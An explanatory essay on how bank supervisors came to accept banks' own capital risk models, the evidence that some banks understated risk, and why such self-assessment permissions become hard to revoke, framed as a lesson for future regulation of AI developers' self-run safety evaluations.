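# Why self-assessment rights become entrenched once regulators grant them: bank risk models and AI safety evaluations

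## How banks came to calculate their own capital requirements

Bank capital rules require a minimum amount of a bank's funding to come from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. Since the 1990s, regulators have let large banks calculate part of that minimum with their own statistical models of risk, known as internal models. These banks hold a self-assessment right, a legal entitlement to have their own measurement of risk accepted in place of the regulator's. Such a right can become entrenched, meaning that it stays in place despite evidence against it because it has become hard to remove. Banks and their regulators have three decades of experience with this problem. AI developers and their regulators may face it next if the law comes to rely on the tests developers run on their own systems.

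### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds its assets with debt and capital. Most of the funding is debt, chiefly deposits, which the bank must repay in full. Capital is the money shareholders put in plus the profits the bank has kept. The bank lends this money out too, rather than holding it in reserve. Shareholders bear losses first, so depositors lose nothing until the capital runs out.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets international standards for bank capital, which its members agree to put into national law. The committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) acknowledges that banks prefer to hold less capital because doing so frees resources for profitable investment.

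How much is enough depends on what the bank owns. Regulators therefore apply a percentage, the risk weight, to each exposure (a loan or other claim on which the bank could lose money). The sum after weighting is the bank's risk-weighted assets. Take an invented bank with €100 billion of assets, and weights chosen for easy arithmetic:

| Asset | Amount (€ billion) | Regulator's risk weight | Risk-weighted assets (€ billion) |
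|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 70 | 40% | 28 |
| Loans to companies | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 48 |

Suppose the bank has €5 billion of capital, all of it the highest-quality kind, called common equity tier 1 (CET1). Its capital ratio is CET1 divided by risk-weighted assets, or 5 / 48 = 10.4%. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum for CET1 at 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, with a buffer of another 2.5% on top. Total capital, which includes lower-quality kinds, must be at least 8% of risk-weighted assets.

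A bank can increase its capital ratio by adding capital or by reducing the denominator, its risk-weighted assets. Lower risk weights reduce the denominator without the bank selling any loans, so it matters who sets them. The regulator sets them under the standardised approach.

### The first permissions, 1996 to 2004

The Basel Committee, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), issued its first capital accord, Basel I, in July 1988. The BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* attributes the accord to worries that the main international banks' capital ratios were deteriorating while the Latin American debt crisis raised their risks, and that differences between national rules gave some banks a competitive edge. The accord called for banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, using weights that regulators set.

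Regulators first let banks use their own models for market risk, the risk of losing money when the prices of shares, bonds, currencies or commodities move. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) recounts that the Committee proposed a standardised method for measuring this risk in April 1993, then agreed to let banks use their in-house models instead after they asked to. Each bank would calculate its "value-at-risk" every day, the loss that, according to its model, its positions would exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The capital charge was the larger of the previous day's value-at-risk and three times the average over the past sixty business days.

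Banks complained that the multiplier of three was too high. The Committee kept it, arguing that extreme price moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply and that the past is an unreliable guide to the future. It also required a higher multiplier for banks whose models made poor forecasts. American regulators went further by requiring any bank with significant market risk to measure it with its own model (Federal Register, 1996).

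The 1996 package also set a floor on the modelled charge for specific risk, the part of a price movement that comes from the issuer of a security and not from the market at large. A bank's modelled charge for this risk could not fall below half the standardised one. The Basel Committee removed the floor twenty months later, in September 1997, for banks that met new modelling criteria. The deadline for putting the package into force had not yet passed. *Modification of the Basle Capital Accord of July 1988* (1997) justifies the change on the grounds that models of everyday price variation had improved enough. The same document concedes that members had not agreed that the models captured default risk. It applied a multiplier of four to any model that could not be shown to capture that risk, a penalty that a bank could remove by improving its model.

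Credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay, accounts for most of a typical bank's capital requirement. The second accord, Basel II, extended the use of internal models to credit risk in June 2004. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks estimate the riskiness of their borrowers themselves, and a formula written by the Basel Committee converts those estimates into a risk weight. The Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004) did not accept the output of banks' full credit-risk models.

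The Basel Committee also said it wanted to keep the total amount of capital in the system broadly unchanged while giving banks incentives to adopt the more advanced methods. The most obvious incentive was a lower capital requirement. To limit how far requirements could fall at first, the Committee set temporary floors based on the 1988 rules. The floor was 95% of the old requirement in 2007 for banks using the simpler version of the IRB approach, then 90% in 2008 and 80% in 2009 for all IRB banks.

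### What one estimate is worth

For mortgages and other retail loans, a bank with IRB approval groups similar borrowers into pools and estimates three quantities for each pool. The probability of default (PD) is the average share of borrowers who default in a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank does not recover from a defaulter, and the bank must estimate it for a downturn, when houses sell for less. Exposure at default is the amount a borrower owes when they default.

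PD times LGD is the expected loss. Banks treat that as a cost of lending and cover it through interest rates and provisions. Capital is there for losses beyond it, and the formula for retail loans gives the amount, K, as a share of the exposure:

K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − LGD × PD

Risk weight = 12.5 × K

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

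G(PD) is the threshold for default. The underlying theory, which Robert Merton developed for single firms and Oldrich Vasicek extended to loan portfolios, assumes that borrowers default when their assets are worth less than they owe. A borrower with a PD of 1% defaults if its asset return is at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average.

R is the correlation, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. The Committee fixed it at 0.15 for mortgages. G(0.999), which equals 3.09, represents an economy so bad that a worse one should occur once in a thousand years. The Committee set this confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates.

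The N[...] term gives the default rate in that thousand-year slump. Multiplying it by LGD gives the loss, and subtracting LGD × PD removes the part that provisions already cover. The factor 12.5 is the reciprocal of 8%, so requiring capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets gives K again.

Now take a pool of mortgages with an LGD of 20%, and let the bank's estimate of PD be either 1% or half that:

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
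|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the thousand-year slump | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Less the PD itself | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Times LGD of 20% (this is K) | 2.0% | 1.25% |
| Times 12.5 (the risk weight) | 25% | 16% |

The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) gives risk weights of 31.33% and 19.49% for the same two default probabilities at an LGD of 25%. The risk weight is proportional to LGD, so taking four-fifths of these figures confirms the results above. Basel II also multiplied the result by 1.06. The 2017 reforms dropped that factor, as the PRA (2020), the British bank supervisor, notes in a summary of the changes for mortgages.

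The 8% minimum requires about €4,000 of capital on a €200,000 mortgage in the first case and €2,500 in the second. If the invented bank's company loans stay at a 100% weight, the same mortgages and the same €5 billion of capital give it a capital ratio of 10.4% with the regulator's mortgage weight of 40%, 13.3% with a weight of 25% and 16.0% with a weight of 16%.

A supervisor also cannot easily tell which estimate is right by counting defaults. Under the formula's assumptions, a pool with a true PD of 1% has a default rate of about 0.6% in the median year, because rare bad years pull the average up. A bank that estimated the PD at 0.5% could therefore look nearly right for a long time.

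The regulator's half of the formula also depends partly on the banks. The Basel Committee set the correlations for retail loans by working backwards from supervisors' records of past losses and from large international banks' own calculations of how much capital they needed.

The rules set minimum values for the inputs. Before the 2017 reforms, the PRA notes, a bank's average loss given default (LGD) on mortgages could not fall below 10%. The reforms replaced that limit with minimums for each exposure. For a mortgage, these are 0.05% for the probability of default (PD) and 5% for LGD, according to the chapter on risk components in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*. A mortgage at both minimums would carry a risk weight of only about 0.7%, or about €55 of capital for every €100,000 lent.

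### How a bank gets a permission and keeps it

A bank may not use the IRB approach until its supervisor has approved its models for a stated set of exposures. Under the entry requirements in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the bank must demonstrate that it meets the standards "at the outset and on an ongoing basis".

The standards cover how a bank designs, documents and uses its rating system, as well as the statistics behind it. For loans to companies, a bank needs at least seven grades for borrowers who are not in default and one for those who are. It must write down its rating criteria clearly enough for outsiders to reproduce the ratings. Where data are scarce, it must make cautious estimates. It must also use its estimates in running its own business. This condition is called the use test, and the Basel Committee (2026) gives separate guidance on it. The idea is that a bank will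 take more care over numbers it relies on itself. The Committee leaves national supervisors to develop detailed procedures for checking that banks meet the standards.

Countries differ on how fully a bank must comply before it can use its own models. In Britain a bank can get permission by showing "material compliance", and can apply for some classes of exposure while leaving others on the standardised approach, according to *Credit Risk*, a summary by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars. The firm explains the material compliance standard as a way to treat new applicants fairly, because banks that already had permission did not have to fix immaterial shortcomings.

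The supervisor continues its review after approval. A bank that falls short of the requirements must either show that the lapse is immaterial or get the supervisor to approve a plan for a timely return to compliance. Meanwhile, the supervisor considers whether to demand extra capital. If the bank offers no acceptable plan, or fails to carry one out, the Basel Committee directs supervisors to "reconsider the bank's eligibility". Under the international text, a bank with a failing model therefore loses its permission only after several steps, and the supervisor decides whether to take the last one.

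### The output floor

At the peak of the 2007–09 financial crisis, "a wide range of stakeholders lost faith" in banks' reported capital ratios, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), which completed the post-crisis reforms. The Committee's studies had also found a worrying degree of variation in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets. The new standard kept the IRB approach but narrowed it. It revised the minimum inputs, ended modelling for shareholdings and for operational risk (losses from fraud, system failures and the like), and limited the total benefit a bank can gain from its models.

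That limit is the output floor. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with the models it has permission to use and once with standardised approaches alone, and then applies this rule:

Risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled total) and (72.5% × standardised total)

Permission to use models can therefore reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets to no less than 72.5% of the standardised total. For the invented bank, the standardised total is €48 billion, so the floor is €34.8 billion. With a PD of 1% on its mortgages, the modelled total is €37.5 billion and the floor has no effect. With a PD of 0.5%, the modelled total drops to €31.2 billion. The bank must then use €34.8 billion, which makes its capital ratio 14.4% instead of 16.0%. The floor reduces the bank's gain from the lower estimate but does not test whether that estimate is right. In the Basel Committee's own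 example, risk-weighted assets are 76 under the models and 140 under the standardised approaches, and the floor raises the modelled total by a third, to 101.5.

The Basel Committee (2017) announced that the floor would be phased in over five years from January 2022. It later moved the start to January 2023, with the floor at 50%, rising to 55% a year later (Basel Committee, *Transitional arrangements*). Governments have fought over the floor since. OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, observes in its *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* that adoption of the 2017 reforms has been uneven across countries. In the United States, the rules to implement them were still proposals in July 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

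The Basel standards do not require any country to let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A country that offers its banks only the standardised approaches complies fully with the standards.

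## What counts as an entrenched permission, and whether bank models qualify

Supervisors have kept accepting banks' internal models through a financial crisis and more than a decade of critical research, although the Basel standards do not require them to. The models may have lasted because they work, or because getting rid of them has become too difficult. The permissions are entrenched only in the second case.

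### Rising costs of exit

The idea comes from research on why political arrangements are hard to reverse. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) borrows the concept of increasing returns from economics. Each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive, so switching to an alternative becomes harder the longer one waits.

He illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. The early draws, which are largely luck, roughly determine the final mix of colours, and by the thousandth ball a single draw hardly changes the mix.

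Pierson takes four conditions that produce this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur: the arrangement is expensive to set up, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, and people plan on it lasting. Politics makes switching harder still, because politicians face the drawbacks of a switch at once, while the benefits arrive later and go to someone else. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". Rule-makers also make some rules hard to overturn so that they bind their successors.

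A permission is entrenched when ending it has become so burdensome that it stays in force despite good evidence against it. The burden may fall on the bank, on the supervisor who would have to do the work, on borrowers if the bank lends less, or on a government that wants its banks to grow. Only burdens that would follow from ending the permission count, not money the bank has already spent.

### Capture, path dependence, legal protection and merit

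A permission can be entrenched without regulatory capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the firms it supervises. Suppose an honest supervisor concludes that a bank's mortgage model is too optimistic, but that revoking the permission would force the bank to cut lending in a recession. She may leave the permission in place for the public's sake. Replacing captured officials would end capture, but it would not make this permission easier to revoke, because her successor would face the same recession.

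Path dependence is a wider idea than entrenchment. In its loosest sense, which Pierson finds unhelpful, it means only that earlier events affect later ones. In the stricter sense he prefers, it means that an arrangement has become hard to reverse. Entrenchment also requires evidence against the arrangement. Driving on the left in Britain is path dependent in the stricter sense, because switching would be very expensive, but it isn't entrenched, because nobody has shown that it is a mistake.

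Lawyers use "entrenched" for a right that ordinary procedures cannot remove. Pierson mentions the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution and the unanimity rules of the European Union. A bank's permission has no such protection, since the supervisor can revoke it. Abolishing the IRB approach for every bank is harder because lawmakers would have to amend EU legislation, but they could do so through the ordinary procedure.

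Finally, a right may last because it works. Pierson warns against inferring this from survival alone, since an arrangement may have won by accident, or the reasons for choosing it may have disappeared. Survival does not show that a right works badly either, since a good arrangement can also be hard to remove.

### The argument that bank permissions are entrenched

The argument has four premises:

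1. A permission benefits the bank that holds it.
2. Evidence showed that banks were misusing their permissions.
3. Supervisors had the power to revoke them.
4. Supervisors mostly added constraints instead.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion does not follow, since supervisors might have added constraints because this was the better remedy. The argument also needs the claim that the burden of revoking permissions stopped supervisors from doing so.

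### What a permission is worth to a bank

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, which introduced the IRB approach in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in its sample, 45 applied to use the IRB approach, nearly all of them large, because the systems it required were expensive.

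The loans these 45 banks had moved to the IRB approach carried an average risk weight of 49%, against 62% for the loans they still had on the standardised approach. Regulators had intended a small discount, to compensate banks for the expense of the IRB approach. Applying the IRB formula to the standardised loans, with the banks' own estimates, gives 59%. The formula therefore accounts for three points of the 13-point gap, and the other ten must come from safer loans or from lower estimates of risk.

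A gap of this size clearly benefits a bank, saving it about €1 of capital for every €100 it lends. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed on the standardised approach. Within those 45 banks, loans already on the IRB approach grew about 8% more than loans not yet approved for it.

### Whether banks understated their risk

The German rollout allowed a better test of banks' estimates than counting defaults in a single portfolio. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, over up to five years. During that time, a bank reported an estimated probability of default (PD) for loans in both approved and not-yet-approved portfolios, but only the PDs in approved portfolios affected its capital requirement.

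A PD describes the borrower, not the loan. Under the usual contract terms, a firm that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them. Two banks that lend to the same firm should therefore report much the same PD, whichever approach applies. Behn and colleagues found that they did not. For the same firm in the same year, PDs were 22 to 29% lower when they counted towards capital. The averages for 2008 to 2012 show which set of estimates was closer to the truth:

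| Company loans of the 45 banks | On the IRB approach | Still on the standardised approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans in default within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) estimated that IRB models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The period studied included a recession, when defaults should exceed their long-run average, but the same banks did not underpredict defaults on their other loans during that recession. Supervisors had also approved the better-performing models first, which should have made the IRB estimates more accurate than those for the other loans.

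The shortfall was largest where banks had most to gain from it. The IRB formula is steepest at low PDs, so taking a little off a safe borrower's PD saves more capital than taking the same amount off a risky borrower's. Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD:

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using reported PDs | The same, using actual default rates |
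|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nearly 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. The safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of that. Banks with thinner capital also reported lower PDs for the same firm in the same year. But the larger of the 45 banks reported higher PDs, which fits less well. Behn and colleagues suggest that larger banks may have had other ways to reduce their requirements.

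PDs on IRB loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than PDs on IRB loans made in the year before it. Banks may have left out unfavourable judgements that are hard for a supervisor to check, such as a low opinion of a firm's managers. They do not seem to have lowered PDs on loans they already had, since those PDs did not change significantly when the loans moved to the IRB approach.

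Banks' models could also understate risk without anyone intending it. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a firm will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan, so banks' books fill up with the loans their models are most wrong about. Behn and colleagues answer that banks charged higher interest on IRB loans, even to the same firm, so the banks appear to have known about the extra risk. This is suggestive, but the interest rates cover only a small part of the sample, and the researchers had to infer them from repayment records and company accounts. They do not accuse the banks of fraud.

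American data show a similar pattern. When several banks share a large loan, supervisors collect each bank's estimate for the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared fifteen banks on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs, with differences of up to a percentage point. That could change the risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by a third, although Plosser and Santos give a maximum of 20% in slides on the same research. The link between low capital and low PDs held when they allowed for lasting differences between banks, so some banks' greater appetite for risk does not fully explain it.

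There are two reasons for caution. First, some of the fifteen banks were still in a trial period, and according to the slides the result holds for those banks alone. Their estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements, though they may have been preparing for approval. Second, the two research teams found opposite patterns across borrowers. In Germany the understatement was worst for safe firms, while in the United States thinly capitalised banks understated risk most for risky ones. Both teams explain their result by the shape of the same formula. Behn and colleagues argue that a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital on a safe loan, and Plosser and Santos argue that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save a given amount. Because the formula can be used to explain either result, the two results give that explanation little support. The teams' shared finding, that banks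 short of capital report less risk, is stronger evidence. Plosser and Santos warn of "the perils of regulation premised on self-reporting" in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

The bias may also be confined to a minority of banks. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks on loans they shared. The banks disagreed widely, but only a few set default probabilities that were systematically high or low.

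For its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies. It then calculated how far each bank's capital ratio would move from a benchmark of 10% if the bank adopted the group's median risk weights. The ratio would move by less than one percentage point for 22 banks, and by as much as two points in either direction for the most extreme. The exercise showed that a bank's capital ratio depended partly on its choice of method. Because nobody knew the true risk, it could not show which banks were right or whether any were biased.

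The studies support a limited version of the premise about misuse. Many banks' estimates were too low, and they were lowest at the banks that most needed the savings, but no one has yet proved that this was deliberate.

### The power to revoke

European supervisors had the legal power to revoke permissions, but the law directs them to try other remedies first. *Article 101 Ongoing review of the permission to use internal approaches*, part of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, requires them to review every permission at least every three years. Like the Basel text, *Article 146* (2013) of the Capital Requirements Regulation lets a bank that no longer meets the IRB requirements either present a plan to return to compliance or prove that the lapse is immaterial. If the bank is unlikely to do either, Article 101 provides for the supervisor to revoke the permission or restrict it to the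 areas that comply.

The equivalent rule for investment firms' market-risk models is worded more bluntly, but it still lets supervisors choose a milder response than revocation. When losses exceed a model's predictions too often, supervisors "shall revoke the permission to use the internal models or impose appropriate measures", according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal database.

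A practical obstacle matters more than the wording of these powers. Supervisors apply them to one bank at a time, but the best evidence of misuse comes from pooling data on many banks. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors assessed each model separately, with few defaults to go on, and did not see the interest rates that made the German estimates look suspicious. A supervisor could accept every result in their study and still be unable to prove that a particular bank's model was wrong. She would then have a reason not to revoke the bank's permission that is unrelated to entrenchment.

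Lawmakers and the Basel Committee, by contrast, write rules for all banks, so pooled evidence is the kind they need. If bank models are entrenched, the clearest signs should be in how the rules changed once that evidence was available.

### Constraints instead of withdrawal

In 2013 the Basel Committee listed its options for reducing unjustified differences between banks. Banks could disclose more, the Committee could give clearer guidance, countries could align their rules, and regulators could set benchmarks, minimums or fixed values for some of the banks' estimates. The list did not include ending the use of internal models for credit risk.

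The 2017 reforms mostly followed this course, with higher minimum inputs and the output floor. But they also withdrew the right to model shareholdings and operational risk, which shows that the Committee could revoke a self-assessment right. Meanwhile, the European Central Bank (ECB) began inspecting the models of banks it supervises and ordering the banks to fix problems. Some individual permissions have also ended. Even if few had been revoked, that would be weak evidence of entrenchment, because a bank that fears losing its permission has a reason to fix its model first.

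Economic theory offers a respectable argument for constraining banks' risk models. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, studies a bank that knows which risk model is right and a regulator that does not. The regulator could deter optimistic models by penalising any bank that reports low risk and then suffers abnormal losses. This does not work when the models disagree only about rare disasters, because a bank that has already failed cannot pay a penalty. Without penalties, the best rule in Colliard's analysis still uses the bank's figures but makes capital requirements less sensitive to them. Even a regulator with no exit costs might therefore choose to keep models and constrain them.

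Colliard is more critical of the constraints that regulators chose. One is the leverage ratio, which sets a minimum for capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights. It is the binding rule for the safest banks, so it limits their lending. Interest rates on loans then rise, and riskier banks gain more from using an optimistic model to lend more. Colliard gives the same warning about floors based on the standardised approach.

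### The case for keeping the models

Banks' models distinguish between borrowers that flat risk weights mostly treat the same. Under the standardised approach, a company without a credit rating gets a weight of 100% whether it is thriving or close to bankruptcy, and only 0.1% of the firms in the German study had a rating. Under Basel I, all the loans in a category required the same capital, so banks had a reason to pick the riskier ones, which paid more.

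The studies critical of the models also contain evidence of their value. Behn and colleagues found that approved models were slightly better at separating future defaulters from other borrowers than models still awaiting approval. The Basel Committee found that banks ranked borrowers in much the same order, and that differences in the banks' assets explained up to three quarters of the variation in their credit risk weights. Banks seem to have known which borrowers were riskier while understating how risky they were. Abolishing the models to correct that understatement would also discard their ranking of borrowers.

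Constraints can correct the level only if regulators set them high enough. In the safest quarter of the German loans, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but the actual default rate was 0.53%. The minimum PD of 0.05% in the 2017 reforms would have made little difference to loans like these. The output floor would do more, but only at banks whose modelled total falls below it.

The reply's point about dates is also fair. The German data end in 2012 and the American data in 2013, before the ECB's inspections, so they describe models that banks have since had to repair. In *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, Alexander (2026) reports that a senior official at the ACPR, the French bank supervisor, believes the inspections and repairs have already dealt with the variability in risk-weighted assets. That may be right, but less variability doesn't rule out bias. The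 Basel Committee observed in 2013 that two banks can report identical figures that are both based on faulty estimates. The repaired models need to be tested against actual defaults, as Behn and colleagues tested the old ones.

### Telling entrenchment from merit

Bank models therefore qualify as entrenched only provisionally. By about 2014 regulators had good evidence that many estimates were too low, yet they kept the IRB approach, which fits the definition. But they also had respectable reasons for keeping it, and the evidence so far does not show that the cost of ending permissions was decisive.

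The most useful evidence would come from cases in which a model's accuracy and the cost of revoking its permission would lead a supervisor to different decisions. For example, two banks might have equally poor models, but without its permission Small Bank would need little extra capital, while Big Bank would need so much that it would have to shrink. Supervisors who judge permissions on merit would treat the two alike, so if only Small Bank loses its permission, cost is the likelier explanation. The same reasoning applies to one bank over time. If a supervisor tolerates a poor model for years and revokes the permission only when the bank has capital to spare, the model's quality doesn't explain why the permission lasted.

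Another test is whether a supervisor would approve the same model if a new applicant submitted it today. Britain's material compliance standard offsets one small advantage that existing permission holders had over new applicants, which concerned only immaterial shortcomings. It would be a much stronger sign of entrenchment if supervisors let banks keep using models with material faults that they would reject in a new application.

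If the repaired models deserve to stay on merit, their estimated probabilities of default should match actual default rates on new loans through the next recession. This should also hold for the safest borrowers and at the banks with the least capital, where the old models did worst.

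## The jump in required capital when a permission is lost

When a supervisor revokes a permission, the bank keeps the same loans and capital, but the regulator's risk weights replace its own, so its required capital rises at once. This rise is the capital cliff. If it is large, a supervisor may tolerate a bad model because revocation looks worse, and the bank may count on that.

### A worked example

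A hypothetical bank has €100 billion of mortgages and €2.5 billion of CET1 capital, and its own model gives the mortgages an average risk weight of 15.6%. That weight is realistic. In 2016 *Model risk, non-cleared swaps and Metro Bank*, a weekly digest on the news site Risk.net, put the typical modelled weight for mortgages at 8% to 20%, against 35% under the standardised approach of the time. The 2017 reforms replaced the flat 35% with weights that depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

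The bank must also meet a capital requirement. *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union*, a 2026 ECB staff paper by Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy, puts the average for banks the ECB supervises directly at 11.2% of risk-weighted assets. That includes the minimum, the buffers and some non-binding guidance.

| Method | Average risk weight | Risk-weighted assets (€ billion) | Capital ratio | Capital compared with an 11.2% requirement |
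|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 15.6% | 15.6 | 16.0% | €0.75 billion above |
| Bank's model with a 72.5% output floor | 25.4% | 25.4 | 9.9% | €0.34 billion below |
| Standardised approach | 35% | 35.0 | 7.1% | €1.42 billion below |

Without an output floor, losing the permission increases the bank's risk-weighted assets by 124% and turns a comfortable surplus into a large shortfall. To meet the requirement again, the bank would have to raise 57% more capital or shed €36 billion of its mortgages.

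With €2.5 billion of capital and the standardised weight, the bank could have held at most €64 billion of mortgages. If it had been that size when it received its permission, it could have given the permission up immediately and still met its requirement. It came to depend on the permission only later, when it used the capital the permission released to make another €36 billion of loans. The German banks that Behn and colleagues studied grew much more slowly than this, and other real banks may too.

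### How large the cliff is in practice

CYBG, the British group that owned Clydesdale Bank and Yorkshire Bank, won permission to model its mortgages and business loans in October 2018. According to GlobalCapital's *CYBG's IRB boost shows how UK big banks benefit*, this raised its CET1 ratio from about 11.4% to about 15.3%. Risk-weighted assets fell by around £4.5 billion for mortgages and £0.8 billion for business loans. If CYBG's capital didn't change, the ratios imply that its total risk-weighted assets fell by about a quarter, so losing the permission would have raised them by about a third.

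That is much less than in the worked example, partly because a real bank also has assets whose weights do not change. But GlobalCapital notes that the permission also reduced the amount of loss-absorbing debt CYBG had to issue, so revoking it would have increased that amount too. CYBG also said it could now compete for loans that its old capital requirement had made unattractive, and a bank that lost its permission would find those loans the hardest to keep.

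The jump looks larger in averages for the whole euro area, but these averages exaggerate it. They compare different loans, and banks have most reason to model the portfolios where modelling lowers required capital the most. Dzezulskis and colleagues report an average risk weight on property loans of 48% under the standardised approach and 13% under the IRB approach. For company loans, the figures are 83% and 43%.

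The estimated effect of the EU's output floor is another measure of this jump. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, calculated that, as of March 2025, a full floor would have added €500.2 billion to the risk-weighted assets of the 23 banks he analysed, an average rise of 8%.

The best official estimate comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks. In *The European banking sector enters period of geopolitical uncertainty* (2026), the EBA uses data from the end of 2025 to project that the new rules, once fully in force, would lower the average CET1 ratio from 16.3% to about 15.3%. Required Tier 1 capital, which is CET1 plus some slightly lower-quality instruments, would rise by 4.7%. The floor would bind 33 banks instead of two, and banks' combined capital shortfall would be €12.7 billion.

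The projection probably overstates the effect because it assumes that banks do not adjust their balance sheets. But the data do not fully capture some temporary reliefs, and the EBA expects standardised risk weights to rise when those reliefs expire. In a later edition, with data from mid-2026, the EBA put the eventual CET1 ratio at 15.1% and found that the floor had a larger effect than before. Dzezulskis and colleagues reach a similar result for the ECB's banks, with required capital up 2.6% in 2030 and 5.0% once the reliefs expire. Walker's €500 billion is also about 5% of the €10.2 trillion of risk-weighted assets in the EBA's sample.

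These figures measure only the part of the discount from internal models that the floor would remove. A bank at the floor still has risk-weighted assets 27.5% below the standardised total. If it lost all its permissions, it would lose that discount too, so its required capital would rise by more than these figures suggest.

### Why a large cliff weakens the threat

Suppose the supervisor revokes the permission of the bank in the worked example. The bank is now €1.42 billion short of the capital it needs. It can sell new shares, save its profits or lend less. Saving enough profit would take several years. To sell shares, the bank must persuade investors who have just heard that the supervisor does not trust its figures. They cannot inspect the model, so they may take the news as a sign of hidden losses. If they do, the share price falls, and large depositors may start to leave. The remaining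 option is to lend less, which hurts borrowers who had nothing to do with the model.

A competent supervisor foresees these consequences. She is responsible for the bank's stability as well as the accuracy of its figures, and the public would notice a crisis after she revoked the permission far more than an optimistic model she left alone. The bank knows this, so it can put off an expensive repair to its model, expecting her to settle for something milder than revocation.

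A simple game with two players makes the logic precise. The bank has a faulty model and moves first, by either repairing it or leaving it alone. If the bank leaves it alone, the supervisor either revokes the permission or tolerates the fault. The costs below are invented:

- Repairing the model costs the bank 2.
- Revocation costs the bank *c*, which stands for the size of the cliff.
- Revocation also costs the public 0.6 × *c*, through lost lending and financial instability.
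- Tolerating the fault costs the public 4, because the bank has too little capital for its risks.

The supervisor chooses whatever costs the public least. The bank predicts her choice and then minimises its own cost.

| Size of the cliff (*c*) | Public cost of revoking | Public cost of tolerating | Supervisor's choice | Bank's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | Revoke | Leave the fault, losing 1 instead of 2 |
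| 5 | 3 | 4 | Revoke | Repair, losing 2 instead of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | Tolerate | Leave the fault, losing nothing |

With a small cliff, the supervisor would carry out the threat, but the bank doesn't mind. With a large cliff, the bank would mind very much, but the supervisor would not carry out the threat. Revocation works as a threat only in between. If *r* is the cost of repair, *h* the harm from tolerating the fault and *k* the public cost of revocation for each unit of cost to the bank, the condition is:

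*r* < *c* < *h* / *k*

Here that means a jump in required capital of between 2 and 6.7. Above that range, a larger jump makes the bank less likely to repair its model.

### When the threat might work anyway

In the game, the bank can predict the supervisor's choice, but a real bank has to guess. With a cliff of 10 and a repair cost of 2, the bank should repair its model if it sees more than a 20% chance of revocation. With a cliff of 20, the threshold falls to 10%. A supervisor who has a reputation for being unpredictable, or who has recently punished another bank as a warning, could therefore deter banks from leaving their models unrepaired even when the cliff is very large.

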